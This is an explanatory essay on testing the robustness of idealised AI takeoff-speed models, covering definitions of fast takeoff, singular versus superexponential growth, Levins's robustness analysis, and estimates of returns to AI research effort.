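# Robustness of conclusions across idealised models of AI takeoff speed

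## What takeoff models are and what robustness analysis does

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. In a "fast takeoff", as described in Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), AI capabilities surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. A slow takeoff would spread the same change over many years. The speed matters for safety because, as Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI systems that improve AI could advance capabilities too fast for safety research, deliberation inside companies and public understanding to keep up.

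The case for a fast takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

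Good's argument gives the direction of change but not its speed. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop of self-improvement may peter out after a few rounds. The review of earlier work in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent runaway improvement.

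AI companies already use AI to do part of their AI research. According to the GovAI briefing *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. In September, OpenAI reported systems that routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that late that month the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at both companies, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. AI research is not yet fully automated, which would require AI systems that can do every task in AI research that people now do.

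So nobody can look up how long earlier takeoffs lasted. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, counts it as evidence against takeoff that no AI architecture had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the disputed claim is about what happens after full automation, which has not happened yet. Well-informed people also disagree widely. Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Two months later, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

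With no past case to consult, researchers reason with idealised models, which deliberately include false simplifications to make them possible to solve or understand. Ord retells an early example from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years as long as researchers keep working on it, and that AI programs take over all of this work. After the first doubling, the programs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4 years, when computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

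The arithmetic is correct, but several of the premises are false. Ord points out that progress in chips has required more and more researchers and capital, that factories need time to produce each new generation, and that physical limits will eventually end the process. This leaves open whether any part of the conclusion still holds.

### Three kinds of growth

In Solomonoff's model, progress gets faster and reaches infinity at a definite date. These two conclusions are easy to confuse, but we can distinguish them by looking at doubling times, meaning the number of months each successive doubling takes on any given measure of AI capability.

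If the list is 12, 12, 12, growth is exponential. The measure grows by the same percentage every year, like savings at a fixed interest rate.

If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months, growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Yet infinitely many doublings cannot be completed in a finite time. The third and fourth doublings together take 7 months, the next four take about 7.6, and the next eight take about 8. Each later batch, twice as large as the one before it, also takes more than 6 months, so the total time grows without limit.

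If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before (9 months, then 6.75, and so on), the doubling times add up to 12/(1 − ¾) = 48 months. This kind of superexponential growth is called singular, because it would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held forever.

The number of doublings complete after each year shows how differently the three lists behave.

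| Months elapsed | 12, 12, 12, … | 12, 6, 4, 3, … | 12, 9, 6.75, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 36 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 48 | 4 | 30 | infinitely many |
| 60 | 5 | 82 | the model gives no value |

Thirty doublings multiply the starting level by about a billion. The 12/*n* path, which has no end date, stays far ahead of the singular path for almost all of the four years. The singular path overtakes it only in the last few hours before month 48, so a singular path is not necessarily a fast one. A policymaker who cares about the first three years would have more to fear from the 12/*n* path, even though it never reaches infinity.

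Takeoff models often obscure the distinction between superexponential and singular growth. Ord shows that in the growth equation most of them use, every superexponential path is also singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. A modeller who adopts that equation to represent accelerating growth therefore also assumes such a date, whether or not there is separate reason to believe in one.

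Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects capability to become infinite. A singular model could still fit a very large range of capabilities before some limit takes over, just as exponential growth describes a young population well until overcrowding flattens the curve into an S. The model must have broken down by the date at which it predicts infinite capability.

### Levins's problem

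Population biologists were in a similar position in the 1960s. Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that, without simplifications, a model of several species that evolve, age and compete in a changing environment might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags. It would contain too many quantities to measure, some of which would take a lifetime each. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and if someone did find a solution, it would be too complicated for people to interpret.

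So biologists simplify, and whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the question. The founders of population genetics, J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, assumed a constant environment, though they knew that real environments vary. They wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. Levins observed that for this purpose it hardly matters if the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, since the effect will lie between the effects of those two constant values.

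This defence works when we can tell in advance how a simplification affects the result. Often we cannot, and then it can be unclear whether the result depends "on the essentials of a model" or on the details of its simplifications. Levins compared this to reading a map. Everyone knows that two regions that touch on the map touch in reality, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model, it is much less obvious which features represent reality and which, like the fibres, belong only to the model.

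His remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If the models still lead to similar results, they support what he called a robust theorem, and "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The shared assumption is called the core assumption, and the simplifications that vary between models are auxiliary assumptions. Robustness analysis means replacing a model's assumptions with different ones and checking whether a result still follows.

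Levins gave one example of success and one of failure. The success was the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He reached it with a model that allowed only a few distinct habitats, and again with one that allowed a continuous range of environments. Both models ignored genetics, so he added a third with a single gene in two variants, which gave the same result.

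The failure is more instructive for studying takeoff. One can derive from the standard equation of population growth that a species with a high natural rate of increase will have a smaller population on average. Egbert Leigh had derived the same result from a quite different system of many predators and prey, but Levins still rejected it as a biological fact. The models agreed because they shared an artefact, in which a high rate of increase also made an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had meant to include this property in the definition of the rate, and it may not hold in nature. Even in the simple equation, adding a term for losses to outside predators can reverse the conclusion.

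### Numbers, mechanisms and mathematical form

*The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) names three kinds of robustness test, each of which changes a different thing about a model. It draws the distinction for a predator-prey model that the mathematician Vito Volterra built to explain a change in Adriatic fish populations. When fishing declined during the First World War, the balance between predatory fish and their prey shifted towards the predators, and it shifted back when fishing resumed (Räz, 2017, *The Volterra Principle Generalized*).

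With *x* for the number of prey and *y* for the number of predators, Volterra's model consists of two equations:

dx/dt = gx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − my

Prey multiply at rate *g* when there are no predators, predators die off at rate *m* when there are no prey, and *a* and *b* set how much each encounter reduces the prey population and increases the predator population. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles, with an average of *m*/*b* prey and *g*/*a* predators. If fishing removes a constant proportion *h* of both, the death rate of predators rises to *m* + *h* and the growth rate of prey drops to *g* − *h*. The average number of prey therefore increases to (*m* + *h*)/*b*, while the average number of predators decreases to (*g* − *h*)/*a*. The Volterra Principle states this result in general terms, that killing both species at a steady rate favours the prey.

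Few biologists think the model is realistic. Its prey would multiply without limit if the predators vanished, its predators never get full, however much they eat, and small additions to the equations change its overall behaviour. The principle still passes all three of Weisberg and Reisman's tests.

A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the model's parameter values change. Here the formulas show that prey gain and predators lose for any positive values of *g*, *a*, *b* and *m*, provided that fishing does not outpace the growth of the prey.

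A result is structurally robust if it still holds when the model's mechanisms are changed. Räz reports that Weisberg added two mechanisms to a predator-prey model and still obtained the Volterra principle. The mechanisms were crowding, which slows the growth of the prey, and satiation, which limits how much a predator eats.

A result is representationally robust if it survives changes to the model's mathematical form. The prey again did better when Weisberg and Reisman replaced equations for whole populations with a simulation of individual animals, which moved through a discrete space in discrete steps under rules that involved chance.

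*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2006) draws on such tests to define a robust theorem more exactly, as a conditional statement that, other things equal, if a certain core mechanism is present, a certain result follows. For the fish, the mechanism is that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. The theorem does not imply that any particular sea contains this mechanism, so researchers have to check that separately.

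Takeoff models can be changed in the same three ways. One can alter the rate at which new ideas become harder to find, add a shortage of computing hardware, or replace a smooth curve with separate generations of AI systems. The third change, to the model's form, is the most demanding test, and results rarely survive it. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, suggest that this test may be most useful when results fail it, since a result that disappears in a new framework can expose an unnoticed assumption in the old one. In an earlier paper, *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen argue that the three tests answer different questions and that their results do not combine into one stronger theorem, which is a good reason to record each result separately.

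For a conclusion about takeoff, the work goes in this order:

1. State the claim precisely enough that each model either yields it or fails to. "Takeoff will be fast" is too loose. "Progress speeds up after full automation" and "growth after full automation is singular" are two claims, and the 12/*n* path satisfies only the one about speeding up.
2. Vary the numbers within the range that the evidence allows, and find the values at which the conclusion changes.
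3. Vary the mechanisms by adding the obstacles that the simplest model leaves out.
4. Vary the mathematical form, above all the treatment of the feedback loop as a smooth and instantaneous process.
5. Judge what any agreement shows. Philosophers have disputed since Levins whether agreement among false models can confirm anything about the world.
6. Look for assumptions that all the models share, since Leigh's many-species system and the simple growth equation agreed for just that reason.

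## Stating a claim about takeoff speed so that models can be compared on it

When two modellers predict a "fast takeoff", one may mean that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within days, and the other that the world economy will soon double in a single year. Either prediction could come true without the other. To compare their models, we need to know which quantity each prediction is about and which events mark the start and end of takeoff.

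### Definitions of fast and slow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). These categories leave out takeoffs that last weeks. A bigger problem, which AI Impacts also notes, is that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are usually ambiguous. Two forecasters could watch the same events and report different durations because they measured from different starting points.

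Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test based on the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be a drastic change.

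In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson restates this test as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If world output took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In his historical data, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and all later doublings had ratios below 2. AI Impacts looked for precedents for anything faster than Christiano's slow takeoff, and Davidson reports that it found a ratio above 4 plausible around the agricultural revolution.

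World output is easier to measure than AI capability, but capability can rise sharply without a matching rise in output. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. Regulation could also keep AI out of the economy while its capabilities surge. Davidson therefore puts more emphasis on a measure of capability, the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them.

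The details of this definition matter:

- Cognitive tasks include everything the brain does at work, even a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020.
- "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, and that it would be profitable to do so. They do not have to actually make the changes.
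- There must be enough computing hardware to replace all the people who do these tasks. A brilliant system that nobody can afford to copy does not qualify.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. If AI learns to do AI research before it learns most other work, a forecaster who counts only research tasks will start measuring takeoff from an earlier date than one who counts the whole economy.

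Another approach is to measure compression, the number of years of progress at the earlier pace that fit into one year. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this idea to technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which considers a century of discoveries arriving in a decade. For AI, one possible unit of progress is effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computing for the quality of the software. For example, Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Davidson wrote his report, says that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the effective compute used in training had recently doubled about every three months. At that pace, five years of progress is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase.

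Some modellers instead ask whether growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date. The answer describes only the shape of the curve, because that date could be next year or a thousand years away.

### One trajectory under each definition

Suppose AI goes from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, including AI research, in nine months. The doubling time of effective compute then drops from three months to about 18 days and stays there.

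The economy responds more slowly, because factories and power stations take time to build. World output grows by 5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 15% in the third, and so on up to 35% in the seventh. In the eighth year, robots remove most of the remaining bottlenecks and output grows by 105%. If output starts at 100, it is 105, 116, 133, 159, 199, 259, 350 and 717 at the end of each successive year.

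| Definition | Result for this trajectory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's durations | AI passes from partial to full automation in months and far beyond human level within another year or so | Moderate |
| Christiano's test | Output more than doubles from year 2 to year 6, before its first one-year doubling in year 8 | Slow |
| Davidson's task interval | 9 months | Fast, if the limit is one year |
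| Compression | The year after full automation contains five years of progress | Fast |
| Singular growth | The doubling time stops shrinking at 18 days | Not singular |

Davidson also suggests measuring the time from 5% to 20% annual growth in world output, which here takes three years. A government that relied on Christiano's test would not see a four-year doubling until the sixth year, more than five years after AI became able to do all cognitive work.

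Conversely, a takeoff can be slow in terms of technology but fast on Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI, which grows quickly from a tiny base, and everything else. AI could develop gradually for years with little effect on total output, until the part it drives is large enough to make the total rise sharply.

A commenter on the essay checked this by supposing that AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when the two are equal, because total output then goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so the total almost doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output provides the rest. On these numbers, takeoff is slow after all.

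With faster growth, however, the essay is right. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, since 1 + 10/8 is twice 1 + 1/8. By then AI has raised total output by only 12.5%, so there has been no four-year doubling. In this simple economy, the result of Christiano's test changes once AI output grows faster than about threefold a year. A disagreement about the test may therefore be a disagreement about one growth rate.

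### Speed, discontinuity and concentration

People also use "fast takeoff" to mean things other than speed. Christiano began his essay by describing a long-running debate about whether advanced AI will come from a breakthrough within a small group, which he labelled "fast takeoff", or from continuous acceleration spread more widely. This contrast combines how quickly AI improves, whether it improves in a jump, and how many groups have it.

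*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, separates these questions. Its map has four outputs:

- whether a feedback loop makes capabilities grow roughly hyperbolically (a form of singular growth) over a wide range;
- whether capabilities jump around human level for reasons other than self-improvement;
- how fast the economy grows once human-level AI has matured;
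- whether many comparably powerful systems exist, or only a few.

The project summarises the positions of Christiano, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic as follows.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings | Roughly hyperbolic, with intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
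| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano, often cast as opponents on takeoff speed, both expect an intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether a jump comes first and whether one project ends up far ahead. Hanson doesn't expect an explosion but does expect the economy to double within months.

A jump could happen if the last step in development makes everything else work. The project's example is whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain. An emulation that was 99% finished would presumably have far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one. A jump would favour concentration, because one developer would presumably reach it first. Rapid growth alone does not imply concentration, since all the leading developers could accelerate together.

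Many takeoff models consist of smooth equations for AI development as a whole. These models cannot produce a jump and do not distinguish one developer from another, so if they predict rapid growth, they support only the part of Yudkowsky's position that concerns speed.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

A modeller who chooses to measure capability must also choose a scale. Ord illustrates this with Elo scores, which rank chess players. An Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies these odds by ten. If a chess program gains 100 points every year, it is correct to say both that its Elo score grows linearly and that its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year.

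The same problem affects superexponential growth. On the path where the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months, the number of completed doublings roughly triples every year (1, 3, 10, 30, 82). Because that number is a logarithm of the original measure, the growth is superexponential on the original scale but only roughly exponential on the logarithmic one. Anyone who reports that AI progress is accelerating therefore has to say which scale they are using.

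Singular growth is more robust to the choice of measure than superexponential growth. The path on which each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before completes infinitely many doublings by month 48, so its logarithm also reaches infinity then. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Growth that is singular on one measure is always singular on any similar measure, even if it is superexponential on only one of them.

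Not all measures of AI are similar in this sense. Ord's example is mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose that an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and that this rate falls by one percentage point every month. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10 and rises to 20 after five months, 40 after seven and a half, and 100 after nine. After ten months the system never fails, so the number is infinite. Each doubling took half as long as the one before, which is singular growth, but over the same ten months the success rate rose linearly from 90% to 100%.

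Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that results from how something is measured. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates would remove it.

Ord argues that a widely used measure of AI progress has the same weakness. The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system can complete 50% of the time. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer task in METR's benchmark, however long, with perfect reliability. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience, and other systems could still be far more capable. So even superexponential growth in time horizons would be weak evidence that general capability was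 heading for a singularity.

Similar doubts apply to software quality, which most takeoff models track. It measures how much AI capability or research labour a fixed amount of hardware yields. If it doubles, the same hardware can do the work of twice as many researchers, so the scale has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on defining intelligence. But Ord points out that even unlimited effective compute might not help with tasks whose results no algorithm can reliably grade, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

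Compression depends less on the scale used to measure AI capability. Ord imagines AI research speeding up progress tenfold, so that each year brings the progress human researchers would have made in a decade. This factor is the same in Elo points, odds or any other measure that ranks systems in the same order, because it compares the dates at which AI reaches the same level. But calculating it requires estimating when human researchers alone would have reached levels that no AI has reached yet.

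### Five claims to test

Five claims cover most of what takeoff modellers disagree about. The first three are about AI progress after full automation, the fourth is about the years before it, and the fifth is about the rest of the economy.

| Claim | Model output that counts for it | Model output that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: after full automation of AI research, progress speeds up instead of fading | Successive doublings of software quality take less and less time | Doublings take the same time or longer, even if the first is very quick |
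| Compression: several years of progress at the earlier pace happen in less than one year | Some period of less than 12 months contains at least three years of progress | No such period contains that much |
| Singularity: growth after full automation is singular | The doubling times add up to a finite total if the model runs forever | The total grows without limit, or growth stops at a finite level |
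| Early speed-up: progress speeds up noticeably before full automation, so that there is no sudden jump | The pace at least doubles while people still do part of the research, and then rises smoothly | The pace stays close to the human-only level until full automation and then jumps |
| Economy: the acceleration spreads to economic growth as a whole | The doubling time of world output also shrinks repeatedly | AI progress accelerates while world output keeps growing at about its earlier rate |

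A test for acceleration has to ignore the initial speed-up from automation itself. Forethought separates this speed-up from what follows, which depends on how strongly the feedback loop responds. If doubling the input more than doubles the output, the next doubling comes sooner, and if it less than doubles the output, progress slows again. The imagined trajectory above satisfies the compression claim but not the acceleration claim, because its doubling time dropped to 18 days and stayed there.

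Progress can also accelerate without meeting the threshold for compression. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid explosion in software slows down after increasing effective compute about a thousandfold. That is ten doublings, or two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. Even if progress accelerated throughout this period, it could fall short of the three years' worth required for compression, unless better or more plentiful chips made up the difference. The three-year threshold is a matter of judgement, but a comparison needs the same threshold for every model.

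One has to examine a model's equation to settle the singularity claim, because a graph of its output is not enough. Ord shows that whether growth is singular depends on the equation over its whole range, so stronger growth in one part can offset weak growth in another. If the modeller caps capability, growth cannot be singular, and the informative test is whether it would be singular without the cap.

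A model that begins at full automation cannot count for or against a claim that there is an early speed-up. For models that include partial automation, Davidson suggests taking the ratio of what people and AI produce together to what people would produce without new AI, and measuring how long it takes to rise from 2 to 10. If the ratio passes 2 well before full automation, the model at least allows for an early speed-up, though doubling cognitive labour may not double the pace of research.

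Testing the economy claim likewise requires a model that includes production outside AI companies. In such a model, Davidson's measure, the time from 5% to 20% annual growth, shows how quickly the change arrives, and the ratios between successive doubling times show how abrupt it is. A model without that production cannot test the economy claim, even if its AI progress reaches a singularity.

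## The basic model of automated AI research and its sensitivity to the numbers

Most models of AI progress after full automation are based on one equation from the economist Charles Jones's semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, people improve technology by doing research, but steady growth lasts only as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. An economy cannot increase its supply of researchers very quickly, but an AI company might be able to if AI systems did the research and each software improvement let the same hardware do more of it.

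Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses this theory to argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. In such an explosion, better software alone greatly accelerates AI progress while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. New hardware takes years to manufacture and install, but developers can use better software almost immediately.

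### From the growth equation to the threshold

GovAI writes the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ

where *A* is software quality and *E* is effective research labour, the amount of research work that people and AI systems do between them. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, which makes the two exponents easier to interpret:

(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes the gain from more research labour. Doubling *E* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the speedup is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. If β is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of *A*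 takes twice as long as the one before.

As long as people do the research, software quality can grow at a steady rate only if extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty. *E*^λ must then rise as fast as *A*^β, which means the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *E* equals λ/β. This ratio, the returns to research effort (*r*), is the number of times software quality doubles each time research labour doubles, so researchers can estimate it from historical data.

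After full automation, research labour (*E*) depends on the software (*A*). GovAI assumes that the two are proportional, *E* = *kA*, and considers two cases. In the first, better software reduces the computing needed to run each AI system. If a system needs half as much, a company can run twice as many copies, so the proportionality is exact. In the second, better software makes training more efficient, which yields more capable systems instead of more copies. *E* is then proportional to *A* only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption GovAI calls potentially questionable.

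Substituting *kA* for *E* gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β)(kA)^λ = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

and the growth rate becomes cA^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, and it makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

If λ is greater than β, so that *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer.

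As Ord pointed out, the ratio between successive doubling times is constant in this equation, so if the doubling times shrink at all, they add up to a finite total. Any *r* above 1 therefore satisfies both the acceleration claim and the singularity claim, and no change in the numbers can make only one of them true.

### Estimating r from past research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, published their work.

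Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers in each subfield in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, as a proxy for research labour. For software quality, they used earlier estimates of how fast each subfield had reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. If methods from 2025 need a third of the computing that 2024 methods did, software quality has tripled. Those estimates give only an average growth rate for each subfield, so Ho and Whitfill assumed that progress had been constant. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

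Central estimates of *r* for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the model and data are sound, is 1.069 to 3.212. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, both include values at which progress would fade.

A different measure of research labour can change the answer even for language models. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and its staff at about 0.85 (2.3-fold), while software quality grew at about 1.1 (threefold). They give computing about two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. Research inputs therefore grew at about 1.15 a year, so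 *r* is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. This is half the highest estimate based on papers and on the other side of the threshold.

Neither measure is good, because both leave out relevant research. A count of language papers misses work in computer vision, which inspired a technique used in the transformer, the design behind most language models. Counting only OpenAI's staff leaves out what the company learns from academics. Ho and Whitfill think that including academic research would probably raise *r*, because academic labour and computing have grown more slowly, and slower growth in inputs means each doubling of inputs achieved more.

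GovAI lists further biases in both directions. Some would make the true value lower than the estimates:

- Computing hardware grew rapidly throughout the period that the data cover, so the estimates may credit software with gains that came from hardware.
- Some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer yields large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing but relatively small ones when they use little. With a fixed stock of hardware, researchers would have fewer new scales to exploit.

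Others would make it higher:

- Most estimates leave out improvements to a system after its initial training, such as further training on particular skills or better software for using tools.
- More capable researchers may be worth more than a proportional number of additional ones. Even a very large group of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

Errors in measuring labour could make the estimate of *r* too high or too low. A narrow definition of a subfield leaves out people who contribute to it, and a broad one includes people who don't. Either error distorts the estimate whenever the number of people counted grows at a different rate from the number who contribute.

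The estimates also come from conditions very unlike those after full automation. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones's model described economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automated research labour might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. They therefore recommend experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much they improve the software. If *r* depends heavily on hardware growth, the estimates could be far too high when applied to a software intelligence explosion. Under one common assumption about how labour and computing combine, the estimates would have to be divided by three, which would put all of them below 1.

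### A worked example on both sides of the threshold

GovAI averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before (2^(−0.39)). GovAI assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double the efficiency of training.

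The first three doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about eight and a half doublings, a roughly 370-fold increase in software quality. GovAI rounds the number of doublings up to nine, which take about 17 months. Software quality in the model becomes infinite after about 19 months, because the doubling times add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.76).

The result is very different if *r* is 0.73, the bottom of one of the credible intervals. With β still at 1.01 and λ lowered to about 0.73, each doubling takes 21% longer than the last. The table compares the months needed in each case, with exponential growth as the middle case.

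| Doublings completed | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 27 | 46 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 98 |
| All later doublings | done by month 19 | 4.5 months each | longer each time |

After 17 months, software quality has increased about 500-fold in the first case and eightfold in the last. The two would be hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes 3.4 months in the first case and 5.4 in the last, and noisy measurements of AI progress could easily obscure that difference.

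*r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ − β, which the data constrain much less than they constrain *r*. Ho and Whitfill say that they can estimate the ratio of the exponents reasonably well, but not each exponent separately. GovAI's example uses a value of λ above 1, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress.

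Suppose instead that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.43, which leaves *r* at 1.39. Each doubling now takes 89% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 37 months instead of 17, and only after software has become about a million times better. So people who agree on *r* could still disagree by a factor of two about when progress reaches that speed, and by a factor of more than 2,000 about how much software must improve first.

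The timing also depends on the starting pace. GovAI's first doubling takes as long as a recent doubling did with human researchers, as if replacing them all with AI brought no immediate speedup. If automation immediately made research eight times faster, every period in the example would be an eighth as long, and the 19 months would shrink to less than two and a half.

### Adding a starting boost and a limit

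Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, includes both this initial speed-up and a limit on how good software can become. It defines full automation as the ability to replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The simulation holds the stock of computing hardware constant and has four inputs.

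| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input plays the role of λ. It is low because it accounts for experiments that need hardware as well as labour, and Forethought's *r* includes the same adjustment. At the median value of 0.3, doubling research labour makes progress only 23% faster (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

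The range for the initial speed-up is based on several rough methods. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated the speed-up for AI progress as a whole at between 2 and 20, with a geometric mean of 5. That corresponds to a speed-up of 10 for software if software accounts for half of progress. A simple economic calculation gave 15. Forethought chose a lower median because less capable AI systems would probably find many of the easier improvements before full automation.

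To estimate *r*, Forethought started with Epoch AI's data on computer vision and made a series of adjustments.

| Consideration | r after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes systems more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after initial training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
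| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software approaches its limit | 1.2 |

Only the first figure is a direct estimate of *r*. For the second, Forethought chose a multiplier of 2 after weighing 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, against 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If the two upward adjustments are wrong and the next two downward ones are right, *r* falls to about 0.6. If only the upward ones are right, it is 4. A separate Forethought estimate, which counts reductions in the cost of running AI but not gains in capability, gave a value between 1 and 2.

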